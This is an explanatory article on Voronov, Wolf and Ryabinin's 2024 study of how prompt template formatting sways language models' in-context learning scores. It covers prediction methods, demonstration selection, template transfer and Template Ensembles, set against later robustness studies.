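# Max Ryabinin's research on prompt format sensitivity in in-context learning evaluation

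## What did Ryabinin and his co-authors set out to test?

A language model's score on a test depends partly on how the tester lays out the questions. Replacing "input:" with "text:", or a space with a line break, can change how many questions the same model gets right. Researchers call this prompt format sensitivity. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) asked whether the higher scores reported for new prompting methods come from the methods themselves or from the layouts their inventors happened to test them with.

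Papers on in-context learning often present results for a single prompt format and don't explain why they chose it. Ryabinin and his two co-authors found that format alone can reduce a strong model's accuracy to the level of guessing, so when two methods are tested with different formats, a lead of a few points is weak evidence that either is better. As a stopgap, they proposed averaging a model's predictions over several formats.

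Max Ryabinin is the last of the three authors, after Anton Voronov and Lena Wolf, and evaluation is not his main field. He received his doctorate from HSE University in 2023 for work on decentralized deep learning, which trains neural networks across many separate computers that are often unreliable and poorly connected. He was a senior research scientist at Yandex Research before joining Together AI, a company that runs a cloud platform for AI. In 2026 he was its vice president of model shaping, and he works on infrastructure for training and customizing models, according to AI Engineer's conference biography, *Max Ryabinin*. He returned to evaluation in 2025 with *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, in which he, Popov, Negodin and colleagues developed RATE, a protocol in which professional translators mark the errors in a machine translation and score its accuracy and fluency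 separately.

### A prompt and its template

The study concerns in-context learning, in which a model does a new task using a few solved examples, called demonstrations, in its prompt. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change. A prompt with two demonstrations is "2-shot", and one with none is "zero-shot".

Something has to turn the examples into running text, and that is the template: a fixed pattern of words, punctuation and line breaks. Voronov and colleagues divide it into four parts:

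- the input verbalizer, which puts the input into words, as in "input: {}", where the braces mark the place of the text
- the output verbalizer, which does the same for the label, as in "sentiment: {}"
- the separator within an example, between its input and its label
- the separator between one example and the next

Take a 2-shot prompt about film reviews, with three short reviews that Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, used as their illustration. In one template it looks like this:

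```
input: Subpar acting.
sentiment: negative

input: Beautiful film.
sentiment: positive

input: Amazing.
sentiment:
```

In another, the input stands bare, the output verbalizer is "It was {}.", a space separates review from label, and a single line break separates the examples:

```
Subpar acting. It was negative.
Beautiful film. It was positive.
Amazing. It was
```

A human reader would label the third review the same way in both. The parts can be combined in any way. For film reviews, Voronov and colleagues allowed four input verbalizers, nine output verbalizers, two separators within an example and three between examples, which makes 4 × 9 × 2 × 3 = 216 templates. Their other three datasets share a list of seven output verbalizers, which makes 4 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 168 templates for each.

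| Dataset | What the model must decide | Classes | Guessing evenly | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | whether a film review is positive or negative | 2 | 50% | 216 |
| DBPedia | what kind of thing a text describes (a company, a village, a film) | 14 | 7% | 168 |
| AG News | the topic of a news article | 4 | 25% | 168 |
| TREC | what kind of answer a question calls for | 6 | 17% | 168 |

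These templates are plain phrases that a researcher might type without much thought, though a few don't suit every dataset. For example, the shared list includes "Topic: {}." and "This is about {}.", which suit news better than TREC's question types. Ryabinin and his co-authors did not try different label words, such as "great" and "terrible" in place of "positive" and "negative", and they list this among the study's limitations.

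### Three ways of choosing a label

A prediction method is the rule that turns the model's probabilities into a chosen label. The study compares three methods, all forms of probability ranking, in which the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns for each allowed label instead of reading an answer the model writes out. In the formulas below, x is the input and y is a candidate label. The prompt always includes the demonstrations, but the formulas omit them.

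Direct, the standard rule, picks the label y that maximizes P(y | x), the probability of the label given the input. In the second template above, it picks whichever of "positive" and "negative" is more likely to follow "Amazing. It was".

Channel turns the question round and picks the y that maximizes P(x | y), the probability of the input given the label. It comes from Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, who derive it from Bayes' rule:

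P(y | x) = P(x | y) · P(y) / P(x)

The denominator P(x) is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect which label is most probable. Min and colleagues also assume that all labels are equally likely beforehand, so P(y) drops out and only P(x | y) is left to compare. In the prompt, each label comes before its review, and the tester checks whether "Amazing." is more likely after "It was positive." or after "It was negative." Direct and Channel would always agree if a model's probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule exactly and the labels were equally common, but in practice they often disagree. The argument for Channel is that the model has to predict every word of the input rather than only a label word, which gives it more information to use when there are few examples.

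Calibration predicts the label from the input, as Direct does, but corrects for bias. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was biased towards some labels regardless of the input. These were labels that appeared often among the demonstrations, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. To measure this bias, they replaced the review with a placeholder such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each of the two labels a probability of 50%, but GPT-3, given the same two demonstrations as above, gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%.

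The correction divides each label's probability by the probability that the same label received on the placeholder. With x₀ for the placeholder, Calibration picks the y that maximizes

P(y | x) / P(y | x₀)

Zhao and colleagues write this as multiplying the vector of label probabilities by a diagonal matrix, W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹, where p_cf is the vector for the content-free ("cf") placeholder. Suppose GPT-3 gives a review 55% "Positive". Under Direct, the prediction is positive. Calibration divides each label's probability by the placeholder's, which gives 0.55 / 0.618, about 0.89, for positive and 0.45 / 0.382, about 1.18, for negative, so the prediction becomes negative. This raises the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. The model's bias toward a label depends on the template and the demonstrations, so the tester has to measure it again for each prompt.

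Calibration and Channel were both supposed to make results more consistent as well as raise scores. Zhao and colleagues reported that Calibration reduced the variance across prompts, and Min and colleagues attributed Channel's advantage to lower variance and better worst-case results. Trying the methods on many templates therefore tests whether they deliver that consistency.

Voronov and colleagues examined two methods of choosing demonstrations in the same way. One, which they call ITM ("implicit topic models"), trains a small model to represent the task as a hidden concept, then looks for the examples that best predict that concept. The other, z-ICL, needs no labeled examples because it retrieves unlabeled sentences similar to the test input and gives them random labels.

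### The templates in the earlier papers

What prompted the suspicion was a simple comparison. In an appendix, Voronov and colleagues list every template from the papers that introduced Calibration, Channel, ITM and z-ICL. For each of the four datasets, the lists have no template in common. For SST-2 the contrast looks like this, with one example for each method:

| Method | Input verbalizer | Output verbalizer | Label words |
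|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Review: {} | Answer: {} | Negative, Positive |
| Channel | {} | It was {}. | terrible, great |
| ITM | sentence: {} | {} | negative, positive |
| z-ICL | Review: {} | Sentiment: {} | terrible, great |

The separators differ as well. The Channel templates run everything together with spaces, while z-ICL puts three line breaks between examples.

Because of this, readers can't simply compare the published figures of two of these papers to decide which method is better. It does not prove that any particular gain came from the choice of template. Voronov and colleagues suggest that Channel might have beaten Calibration in the paper by Min and colleagues because of a favorable set of templates. But Min and colleagues re-ran a form of calibration, under the name "Direct++", on the same four verbalizers as Channel, rather than copying old figures. The best Channel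 variant still scored 3.1 points higher on average accuracy and 7.2 points higher in the worst case. Four phrasings are few, though, and they may happen to suit Channel.

A larger pool is the obvious answer to that, although the pool in *Mind Your Format* is not quite neutral either. Four of its nine output verbalizers for SST-2 are the ones Min and colleagues used. Zhao and colleagues had tried many longer formats, including full questions and imitations of web pages, but only their plain "Input" and "Sentiment" pair has a close match in the new pool, with different capitalization.

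Other researchers had shown that formatting matters before Voronov and colleagues did. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) used randomly chosen demonstrations and ordinary prompting. They found a spread (the highest minus the lowest accuracy over a set of templates) of up to 76 points for one model, and noticed that a format's success with one model is a poor guide to its success with another. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and found that the ranking of 20 models changed with the wording, but they did not study the effect of demonstrations. *Mind Your Format* added tests of the improvement methods themselves, and of whether a good template stays good when the tester changes the prediction method or the demonstrations, as well as the model.

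### Models and runs

The authors began with 23 base models, which are trained only to continue text. They wanted models that benefit from demonstrations, so they compared each model's 2-shot accuracy with its zero-shot accuracy, using three prediction methods on four datasets. This gave 12 comparisons per model, each averaged over 10 random templates. They kept a model if the demonstrations helped in at least 8 of the 12. That threshold is not high, since 12 coin tosses produce 8 or more heads about one time in five, but GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL, OPT 1.3B and Llama 2 7B failed to meet it.

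The remaining 19 belong to the GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, BLOOM, OPT, Pythia, LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon families. Voronov and colleagues added two instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests), Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, for a total of 21. The abstract gives the range of sizes as 770 million to 70 billion parameters, but the smallest model in the final table, Falcon 1B, has a billion. The lower figure appears to refer to GPT-2 Large, which they had dropped at the selection stage.

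For the main measurements, they drew three random sets of demonstrations and ran each with 10 random templates, for 30 runs per model, dataset and method. They reported the mean accuracy and its standard deviation. Prompts contained two demonstrations when they compared prediction methods and four when they compared ways of choosing demonstrations. The original ITM and z-ICL papers also used four.

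Training ITM's concept model takes about 30 hours on one high-end graphics processor even for GPT-2 Large, so Ryabinin and his co-authors used the one ITM's inventors had already trained and gave all 21 models the demonstrations it had selected. In the main comparison, they paired ITM and z-ICL with Direct to separate the effect of the examples from that of the prediction method. The original setups had used Channel, and an appendix repeats part of the experiment with Channel.

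Computing time also explains the small sample of templates. One pass of all the models over 10 templates, in a single setup, took between 17 and 48 hours on one processor, depending on the dataset. Ten templates are under 5% of the 216 possible for SST-2, so any given sample may well miss the best and worst ones. Because the 30 runs differ in both demonstrations and templates, the standard deviation reflects variation from both. To test whether good templates carry over from one model to another, the authors instead fixed the demonstrations, ran every model on the same 30 templates, and compared which ones performed best.

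## How much does the template change the results, and does a good one carry over?

With two demonstrations and the standard Direct method, Falcon 7B labels 77% of SST-2's film reviews correctly on average. The standard deviation over its 30 runs is 16 points, so a run at 61% or 93% would not be unusual. On DBPedia the same model averages 40% with a standard deviation of 21 points. In tests by Min and colleagues, Channel beat a form of calibration by 3.1 points, which looks small compared with these standard deviations.

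The table gives accuracy in percent under Direct, with the standard deviation in brackets, for four of the 19 base models that Voronov and colleagues tested.

| Model | Dataset | No demonstrations | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | SST-2 | 72 (9) | 77 (16) | 83 (16) |
| Falcon 7B | DBPedia | 50 (6) | 40 (21) | 49 (18) |
| Falcon 40B | SST-2 | 76 (5) | 79 (17) | 92 (7) |
| Falcon 40B | DBPedia | 45 (3) | 42 (15) | 54 (6) |
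| OPT 66B | SST-2 | 73 (12) | 65 (15) | 84 (13) |
| OPT 66B | DBPedia | 41 (3) | 34 (16) | 40 (16) |
| Llama 2 70B | SST-2 | 85 (5) | 83 (14) | 92 (9) |
| Llama 2 70B | DBPedia | 48 (4) | 46 (15) | 60 (5) |

The authors write that even the largest models have deviations of up to 35% of their mean scores. That is about right for Falcon and Llama 2 but too low for OPT 66B, whose deviation on 2-shot DBPedia is 47% of its mean. They also write that adding demonstrations does little to reduce the problem. This holds for the weaker models. GPT-J's deviation on AG News, for example, rises from 19 points with two demonstrations to 23 with four. But the claim is too pessimistic for the strongest model, Llama 2 70B, whose deviation falls on all four datasets, including from 15 points to 5 on DBPedia.

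This variation comes from both the template and the changing demonstrations. The runs without demonstrations vary only in the template, and their deviations are much smaller, mostly 3 to 10 points. The choice of demonstrations shouldn't get credit for the whole difference, because a zero-shot prompt also has no separator between examples, and a template may matter more when it is repeated in the prompt.

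Adding two demonstrations can also lower scores. Under Direct, none of the 19 models had a higher average on DBPedia or AG News with two demonstrations than with none. This is likely due to a bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3, which tended to predict labels that appeared in its prompt. Two demonstrations can show at most two of DBPedia's 14 labels.

Voronov and colleagues claim in their abstract that a poor template can reduce even the strongest models and methods to random guessing. Their tables give only means and standard deviations, so a reader can't identify the template responsible. The results for Direct on SST-2 make the claim believable. Falcon 40B has a mean of 79% and a standard deviation of 17 points there, which would result if a quarter of its runs scored 50%, the level of guessing, and the rest scored about 89%. Other mixtures also fit, and the two numbers guarantee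 only that at least one run scored around 65% or lower.

### Comparing prediction methods on many templates

Channel and Calibration were supposed to make the layout matter less. These are Falcon 40B's 2-shot results, again in percent with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Dataset | Direct | Channel | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79 (17) | 81 (9) | 87 (13) |
| DBPedia | 42 (15) | 83 (6) | 85 (12) |
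| AG News | 64 (23) | 79 (9) | 80 (6) |
| TREC | 36 (7) | 41 (6) | 45 (6) |

Across all the models, Calibration has the highest mean in 82.5% of comparisons on DBPedia, 60% on TREC and 57.5% on AG News. On SST-2, each of the three methods has the highest mean about equally often. Channel has the lowest deviation in 80% of comparisons on SST-2 and more than half on DBPedia and AG News, though Calibration varies less on TREC. A tester who can try only one template might prefer Channel, while one who can average over many might prefer Calibration. Voronov and colleagues recommend choosing a method based on its intended use.

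Those percentages pool the zero-shot and 2-shot runs, which makes Direct look better than it does in the 2-shot runs alone, where it never has the highest mean for any base model on any dataset. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that the advantages of the newer methods become "less apparent" once the template is taken into account. The paper notes that the ranges of scores overlap. That overlap matters a great deal to someone who tests each method once on an arbitrary template, but much less to someone who averages over 30 runs.

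The chance that a lucky template reverses the ranking of two methods depends on the dataset, according to a rough calculation that is not in the paper. Suppose Falcon 40B's scores follow a bell curve, and a tester independently draws one run of Direct and one of Calibration. Direct would score higher about one time in three on SST-2, where its true average is eight points lower, and about one time in 80 on DBPedia, where the gap is 43 points. A lucky template could therefore easily mislead a tester on SST-2, or when comparing Channel with Calibration on most datasets, but it is unlikely to do so when comparing Direct with either of them on DBPedia.

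The claim about guessing also does not hold in every case. Falcon 40B with Calibration averages 80% on AG News, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Guessing would give 25%, about nine standard deviations lower, which is farther than any one of 30 runs can be from their mean.

The two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, are sensitive as well. On 2-shot AG News, Llama 3 scores 77% with a deviation of 18 points, and Mistral scores 82% with a deviation of 7. These figures correct for three of the paper's tables for these models, which appear to have the AG News and TREC columns swapped. Those tables list Mistral at 40% on AG News and 82% on TREC, while the table of ensemble results has these figures reversed. The reversed order must be right, because every base model also scores much lower on TREC.

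Voronov and colleagues conclude that Direct performs about as well as the other two methods on these models. On AG News, Mistral does slightly better with Direct than with either alternative. DBPedia is again the exception, with Calibration raising Mistral from 64% to 91% and Llama 3 from 56% to 85%.

### Do better-chosen demonstrations help?

ITM and z-ICL are meant to improve the demonstrations. ITM chooses examples using a learned task concept, and z-ICL pairs retrieved sentences with random labels. The study compares both with randomly chosen labeled examples, using four demonstrations and the Direct method.

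z-ICL never has the best mean. In the 76 pairings of a model with a dataset, it beats random choice three times, ties twice and loses 71 times. Its scores vary less than the others', but there is little to admire in that when they are this low. On TREC they run from 19% to 34%, where guessing evenly would give 17%.

The comparison also puts z-ICL at a disadvantage, because z-ICL is designed to work without labeled data, while the random baseline has four correctly labeled examples. But Llama 2 70B does no better with z-ICL than with an empty prompt, scoring 75% versus 85% on SST-2, 28% versus 48% on DBPedia, 60% versus 78% on AG News, and 34% with both on TREC.

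ITM's results are more mixed. The counts below come from the paper's rounded means for the 19 base models, and the last column gives the average difference.

| Dataset | ITM higher | Random choice higher | Tied | Average effect of ITM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4 | 13 | 2 | −2 points |
| DBPedia | 15 | 2 | 2 | +7 points |
| AG News | 19 | 0 | 0 | +6 points |
| TREC | 0 | 19 | 0 | −9 points |

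Voronov and colleagues write that advanced selection methods often do worse than random choice, and also that ITM raises average performance in most cases. z-ICL does worse even more frequently than "often" suggests. Neither statement describes ITM well, since it wins 38 of the 76 pairings, exactly half, and loses 34. The outcome depends on the dataset. Between AG News and TREC, ITM helps every model on one and hurts every model on the other.

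That agreement is weaker evidence than 19 separate confirmations would be, because every model received the same ITM demonstrations. An unlucky selection for TREC would have hurt them all.

Ryabinin and his coauthors also reran both methods with Channel, the original setup. They first used the original template with five different selections of demonstrations, then held the demonstrations fixed and tried 10 random templates. For z-ICL on SST-2, switching to random templates cut GPT-J's accuracy from 86% to 61%, but GPT-NeoX's only from 83% to 80%.

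For ITM, the random templates did better than the original one in eight of ten cases. LLaMA 7B's score rose from 81% to 87% on SST-2 and from 68% to 80% on DBPedia. Ryabinin and his coauthors nevertheless conclude that some of the gains from both methods came from a well-chosen format. The GPT-J result supports this for z-ICL, but most of the ITM results suggest the opposite, since ITM's inventors seem to have picked a template that understated their method's performance. The rerun also can't show exactly how much of any gain came from the format, because it has no random demonstrations for comparison.

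"Mind Your Format" also measures the effects of the template and the demonstrations separately, which its main experiment does not. With the template fixed, the deviation across selections of demonstrations was usually 5 points or less. With the demonstrations fixed, the deviation across templates was between 4 and 12 points, and it was the larger of the two in nine of twelve cases.

Voronov and colleagues found a third cause by accident, and it had a larger effect than the other two. The original paper on ITM reports 17% for LLaMA 7B on DBPedia, but they got 68% with the same template. They attribute the difference to the original preprocessing code, which split text into tokens (the units a model reads) in a way that suited only GPT models.

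### Does a good template carry over?

If one template were best for every model and method, testers could find it once and all use it. To check, the authors ranked the same 30 templates in two settings, took the ten best from each, and measured how far the two lists overlap. Their measure is Intersection-over-Union (IoU), the number of templates on both lists divided by the number of distinct templates on either. If the lists share k templates, then

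IoU = k / (20 − k)

Two top tens that share six templates have an IoU of 6/14, or 0.43, and two that share seven have an IoU of 7/13, or 0.54. An IoU above 0.5 therefore means they share at least seven. The paper gives no chance level, but two top tens drawn at random from 30 templates would share 3.3 on average, for an average IoU of about 0.21.

The cutoff of ten templates is based on how quickly accuracy falls down the ranking. Averaged over the models, the tenth-best template reaches about 90% of the best one's accuracy, though the drop is steeper on DBPedia and TREC. The demonstrations stay the same in this test, so the template alone causes the drop.

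With Direct and two demonstrations, the IoU between models exceeds 0.5 for only a few pairs on any dataset. Two unrelated rankings would exceed 0.5 about once in 200 tries, so chance alone would account for about one of the 171 pairs that 19 models make. The best templates often differ even between models of the same family, which have similar architecture and training data. *Does Prompt Formatting Impact LLM Performance*, a summary on the DAIR.AI Academy website of a November 2024 study, reports instead that similar templates work best for models within a family, but that templates transfer poorly between families.

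Changing the prediction method while keeping the model gives these average overlaps:

| Dataset | Direct and Calibration | Direct and Channel | Channel and Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| DBPedia | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| AG News | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| TREC | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The best templates for Direct and Calibration overlap the most on every dataset, as expected, since Calibration starts from Direct's probabilities. On TREC, the overlap between Direct and Channel is barely above chance, so a researcher who tunes a template for Direct learns almost nothing about which templates will work best with Channel.

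Even so, the researcher may lose very little accuracy. Suppose 20 of the 30 templates are equally good for two models, the other ten are bad for both, and the good ones are ranked by chance. The two top tens would then share five templates on average, for an IoU of about a third, even though any template from one model's list would work just as well on the other. Many of the IoU values in the table are no higher than that. A low IoU shows that the lists differ, but it is weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by using the wrong one.

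Voronov and colleagues go too far when they say that testing several models on one format will "inevitably" underrate all but the model it was tuned for. The direct test would be to measure how much performance drops when one model's best template is used on another, and they don't tabulate this.

They also computed a rank correlation over all 30 templates, which showed higher agreement than IoU but was still far from perfect. They prefer IoU because two models can have a high correlation merely by agreeing on the bad templates. That agreement would still be useful to a tester who only wants to avoid very poor results.

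The rankings are also unstable within a single setup. On AG News, going from two demonstrations to four can change the top ten templates considerably, even when the demonstrations are selected the same way. Some of the disagreement between models may therefore be ordinary instability that would appear with any change.

### No part to throw out

When the SST-2 templates were compared part by part, no wording or separator was reliably bad, so there was no single culprit to ban. "It was {}." is the best output verbalizer for Llama 2 70B under Direct and one of the worst for Falcon 40B. This is better evidence than a low IoU that the models really disagree, because near-ties are unlikely to put the same phrase at opposite ends of two rankings.

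A template's performance also doesn't follow simply from how well its parts do on average. For Falcon 40B, "sentiment: {}" is among the worst output verbalizers on average, but the model's best template under Direct combines it with "input: {}", a line break before the label and a blank line between examples. This is the first layout shown earlier for the film reviews.

Voronov and colleagues defend testing ITM on random templates against the objection that a template is part of the method it came with. They reply that the best format changes with the model and the number of demonstrations, so a method's inventors would have to find a new one for each setup, and inventors often don't explain how they found the first. This reply is fair unless a method comes with a clear procedure for choosing its template, in which case the test should include that procedure.

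Ryabinin and his coauthors conclude that a comparison is reliable if it either averages results over several templates or tests every setting with its own best template. An average estimates what someone would get with an arbitrary reasonable template, while the best template shows what a method can reach after tuning, so a method could win on one measure and lose on the other. Testers who average must also report the variation across templates, which often leaves no clear winner.

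The highest of 30 template scores is partly luck, so the tester has to choose the template on one set of labeled examples and measure accuracy on another. Tuning also takes a lot of computation. Trying 30 templates for every combination of 19 models, three prediction methods and four datasets requires 6,840 evaluations for just one set of demonstrations.

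## Does averaging over several templates solve the problem?

To avoid the expense of tuning a template for every setting, Voronov and colleagues propose Template Ensembles. The tester picks several templates at random and combines the model's predictions from all of them. For each test input, the tester:

1. formats the input and the demonstrations in N different templates
2. runs the model on each of the N prompts and records the probability of every allowed label
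3. averages the N probabilities for each label
4. chooses the label with the highest average

With f₁ to f_N for the templates, the chosen label is the y that maximizes

(1/N) · Σᵢ P(y | x, fᵢ)

Averaging over several templates requires no training and no ranking of the templates beforehand, but the model has to run once per template on every input. For most models and prediction methods, accuracy stopped improving once the ensemble had four or five templates. Smaller ensembles were unstable because a single poor template could lower their accuracy, so the authors chose five. A template only has to be tuned once, whereas an ensemble of five requires five times as much computation for every later prediction.

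A simpler rule would be majority voting, in which each template's top label counts as one vote. Voronov and colleagues tried this early on and dropped it because it did poorly on tasks with many classes. They give no figures. For example, five templates could each rank a different DBPedia label first, at 35%, and all rank "village" second, at 30%. Voting would produce a five-way tie that excludes "village". Averaging would pick "village", since every other label would average less than 10% if the remaining probability were spread evenly.

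### Results on the original datasets

The table gives some of the 2-shot results, as accuracy in percent with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | Dataset | Method | One template | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | SST-2 | Direct | 83 (14) | 95 (1) |
| Falcon 40B | SST-2 | Direct | 79 (17) | 93 (1) |
| LLaMA 7B | SST-2 | Direct | 73 (17) | 81 (16) |
| Llama 2 70B | TREC | Direct | 41 (7) | 42 (9) |
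| Llama 2 70B | TREC | Calibration | 51 (6) | 57 (2) |
| Falcon 40B | TREC | Channel | 41 (6) | 52 (3) |

Ryabinin and his coauthors tried ensembles on nine base models with SST-2 and TREC, and on the two instruction-tuned models with all four datasets. With three prediction methods, that makes 78 comparisons. The ensemble has the higher mean in all 78 and the smaller deviation in 72.

The gains are uneven, though. LLaMA 7B with Direct still varies almost as much on SST-2 as it did with one template, and Llama 2 70B with Direct gains only one point on TREC. Its deviation there rises from 7 points to 9, but this means little because the ensemble figures come from only five runs, and a deviation estimated from five runs is typically off by about a third. The very small deviations are uncertain for the same reason. The paper also doesn't specify whether those five runs used different demonstrations.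 If they all used the same ones, some of the drop in deviation isn't due to averaging.

Ensembles also help show whether the newer prediction methods' gains come from lucky templates. When both methods use ensembles, Calibration's lead over Direct, averaged over the nine base models, grows from 5 points to 7 on SST-2 and from 9 to 13 on TREC. This is good evidence that Calibration's advantage on these datasets is real.

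The "one template" column is an average over randomly chosen templates, so an ensemble can beat it without beating the best template in the pool. For example, Llama 2 70B's average of 83% and standard deviation of 14 points would result if 57% of its runs scored 95% and the rest scored 67%. The ensemble, at 95%, would then only match the good templates. That is still useful to someone who has no labeled examples and can't tell which templates are good.

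*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) makes the stricter comparison, though with numerical ratings instead of labels. For most of the models it tested, a model's average ratings over 58 prompts correlated more strongly with the reference scores than its ratings from any single prompt.

### When one template is badly wrong

Suppose a model gives a film review probabilities of 0.60, 0.55, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.05 of being positive under five different templates. Four of the five favor "positive", but the mean is 0.48, so the ensemble predicts "negative". Averaging gives a confident prediction more influence than a less confident one, which helps if the model is confident for good reason but hurts if the fifth template has triggered the kind of bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3.

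Voting ignores confidence and would answer "positive" here. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if more than half of an odd-sized committee of models agree on an answer and keep it when the input changes slightly, the vote can't change, whatever the other members do. The same reasoning applies to templates, so with five templates, it is enough for three to agree and hold steady. The vote can still be wrong, because those three may agree on a wrong answer.

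The problem of the bad template appeared in practice when Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several remedies in *When Punctuation Matters*. They tested eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, on 52 classification or multiple-choice tasks. Every prompt had two fixed demonstrations. The templates differed in capitalization, punctuation, spacing and the numbering of answer options, but not in wording.

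Ensembles of five templates significantly reduced the spread on four of the eight models. They also lowered accuracy compared with ordinary 2-shot prompting. Seleznyov and colleagues examined the individual templates and found that one sometimes performed badly enough to degrade the averaged probabilities.

This is hard to reconcile with 78 gains out of 78, but a difference in baselines may explain part of the discrepancy. Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin used the mean accuracy over templates as their baseline, while Seleznyov and colleagues used the median. If five templates score 90, 90, 90, 90 and 55, the mean is 83 and the median is 90. An ensemble that scores 88 is then five points above the mean but two points below the median. The two studies also used different models, tasks and templates, so the choice of baseline is unlikely to be the full explanation.

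### Correcting the bias instead

In the same comparison, a method called Batch Calibration reduced the spread significantly on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all eight, with almost no extra computation. It works like Calibration but estimates the bias from real test inputs instead of a placeholder. The tester averages each label's log-probability over a batch of B inputs and subtracts that average from the label's log-probability on the input in question:

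score(y) = log P(y | x) − (1/B) · Σⱼ log P(y | xⱼ)

The method picks the label with the highest score. This works well if the classes are about equally common. If they aren't, it corrects a real difference in frequency as if it were bias. For example, if 90% of the reviews in a batch are positive and the model always gives the correct label a probability of 95%, the formula raises the threshold for "positive" from 50% to about 91%. A new review that the model rates 85% likely to be positive is then labeled negative.

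Seleznyov and colleagues tested this by removing examples from their datasets until the most common class made up 90% of those left. This hurt Batch Calibration more than any other method. Its average rank among the five methods, where 1 is best, worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, while ordinary 2-shot prompting improved from 2.9 to 2.7 and overtook it. Template Ensembles improved from 3.5 to 3.3 but still ranked below both.

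Fine-tuning (further training) on varied templates ranked first in both conditions, at 1.7, because it greatly raised accuracy. But it significantly reduced the spread on only one of the eight models. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) reports a similar result for four models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others. The simplest method, using one template per training batch, raised Llama 3.2 1B's text-overlap score on its worst templates from 0.21 to 0.36, on a scale of 0 to 1. Two more elaborate methods, which explicitly reward consistency across prompts, mostly did no better. With every method, the gap between the best and worst prompts remained at 40–57% of performance.

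### Voting after all

Averaging and Batch Calibration both need the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models don't always reveal. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, two leading models of early 2025, Seleznyov and colleagues therefore replaced averaging with a majority vote. They used 10 of the 52 tasks, with these average results:

| Model | Accuracy, one template | Accuracy, voting | Spread, one template | Spread, voting |
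|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 62.5% | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 74.2% | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |

Voting reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 model-task pairs. The two large models had less spread to reduce than small models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 16 points on the same tasks, but they still varied by 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

Seleznyov and colleagues attribute the better result to voting being less sensitive to outliers. That is plausible, but they used averaging only on the small models and voting only on the two large ones, so the difference could also come from the models. Their classification tasks had at most four possible answers, so they did not test the objection about many classes.

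Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, tested voting across prompts on TREC, which has six classes. GPT-4o mini classified 500 questions using 20 prompts that differed only in wording, and its accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the prompt. On average, two prompts agreed on 71% of the questions. Votes over five prompts agreed on nearly 90%, and votes over ten on 95%, while accuracy rose by about 9%. Some of the extra agreement may come from overlap, because two random groups of ten from a pool of 20 share five prompts on average. Even so, voting evidently helped with six classes.

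Liu warns that voting doesn't necessarily make answers more correct. On a fact-checking task, the same model and Llama 3.1 8B chose the exact label only about 30% of the time, and changing the wording made little difference. If a model makes the same mistake under most wordings, voting will still select the wrong answer.

For numerical ratings, averaging may be the better choice. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test, on three datasets, of language models that rate text in place of people. Ratings averaged over reworded prompts correlated with human scores at 0.54 to 0.55, compared with 0.44 to 0.47 for the most common rating. This makes sense because the average of a 2 and a 4 is a meaningful rating, whereas labels such as "company" and "village" can't be averaged.

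A stricter rule accepts a rating only if more than half of the prompts agree on it. This rule had the highest correlations, 0.55 to 0.63, but it leaves out the cases without agreement, which are probably harder. With averages used for those cases, the correlations fell to between 0.51 and 0.61, below plain averaging on two of the three datasets.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) came closest to testing template averaging on recent models. In *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, they had Claude 4.5 models answer several rewordings of each question and took a majority vote, but they didn't vary the template around the question. Across six benchmarks, Claude 4.5 Haiku gained an average of 1.8 points over a single answer. The best number of versions averaged 4.3, close to the four or five templates in the original study.

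About half of that gain did not come from rewording the question. Voting over repeated answers to the same question, which vary because the model samples its words partly at random, gained 0.9 points. The benefit also shrank as the models got stronger. On a multilingual test of 400 questions, rewording gained 2.75 points for Haiku, 2 for Sonnet and 0.25 for Opus, the largest of the three. The gain for Opus amounts to one question, which is small for several times the cost.

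Kozodoi and colleagues also found that more variety does not always improve accuracy. Adding typos made the answers differ on 38% of questions, compared with 27% for rewording, but it raised Haiku's accuracy less than rewording did and lowered Opus's score on the multilingual test from 88.25% to 87%.

### Averaging predictions and averaging scores

Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin recommend two kinds of averaging. A Template Ensemble averages the model's predictions across templates, which creates a new and usually steadier classifier. They also recommend averaging scores over several templates to show how the model performs with a typical prompt.

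The average score of several templates can be far from the score of their majority vote. Suppose three templates answer the same three questions, each with two possible answers. If each template gets just one question wrong, a different one for each template, their average score is 67%, but the majority vote gets every question right. If each template gets just one question right, again a different one, the average is 33% and the vote gets every question wrong.

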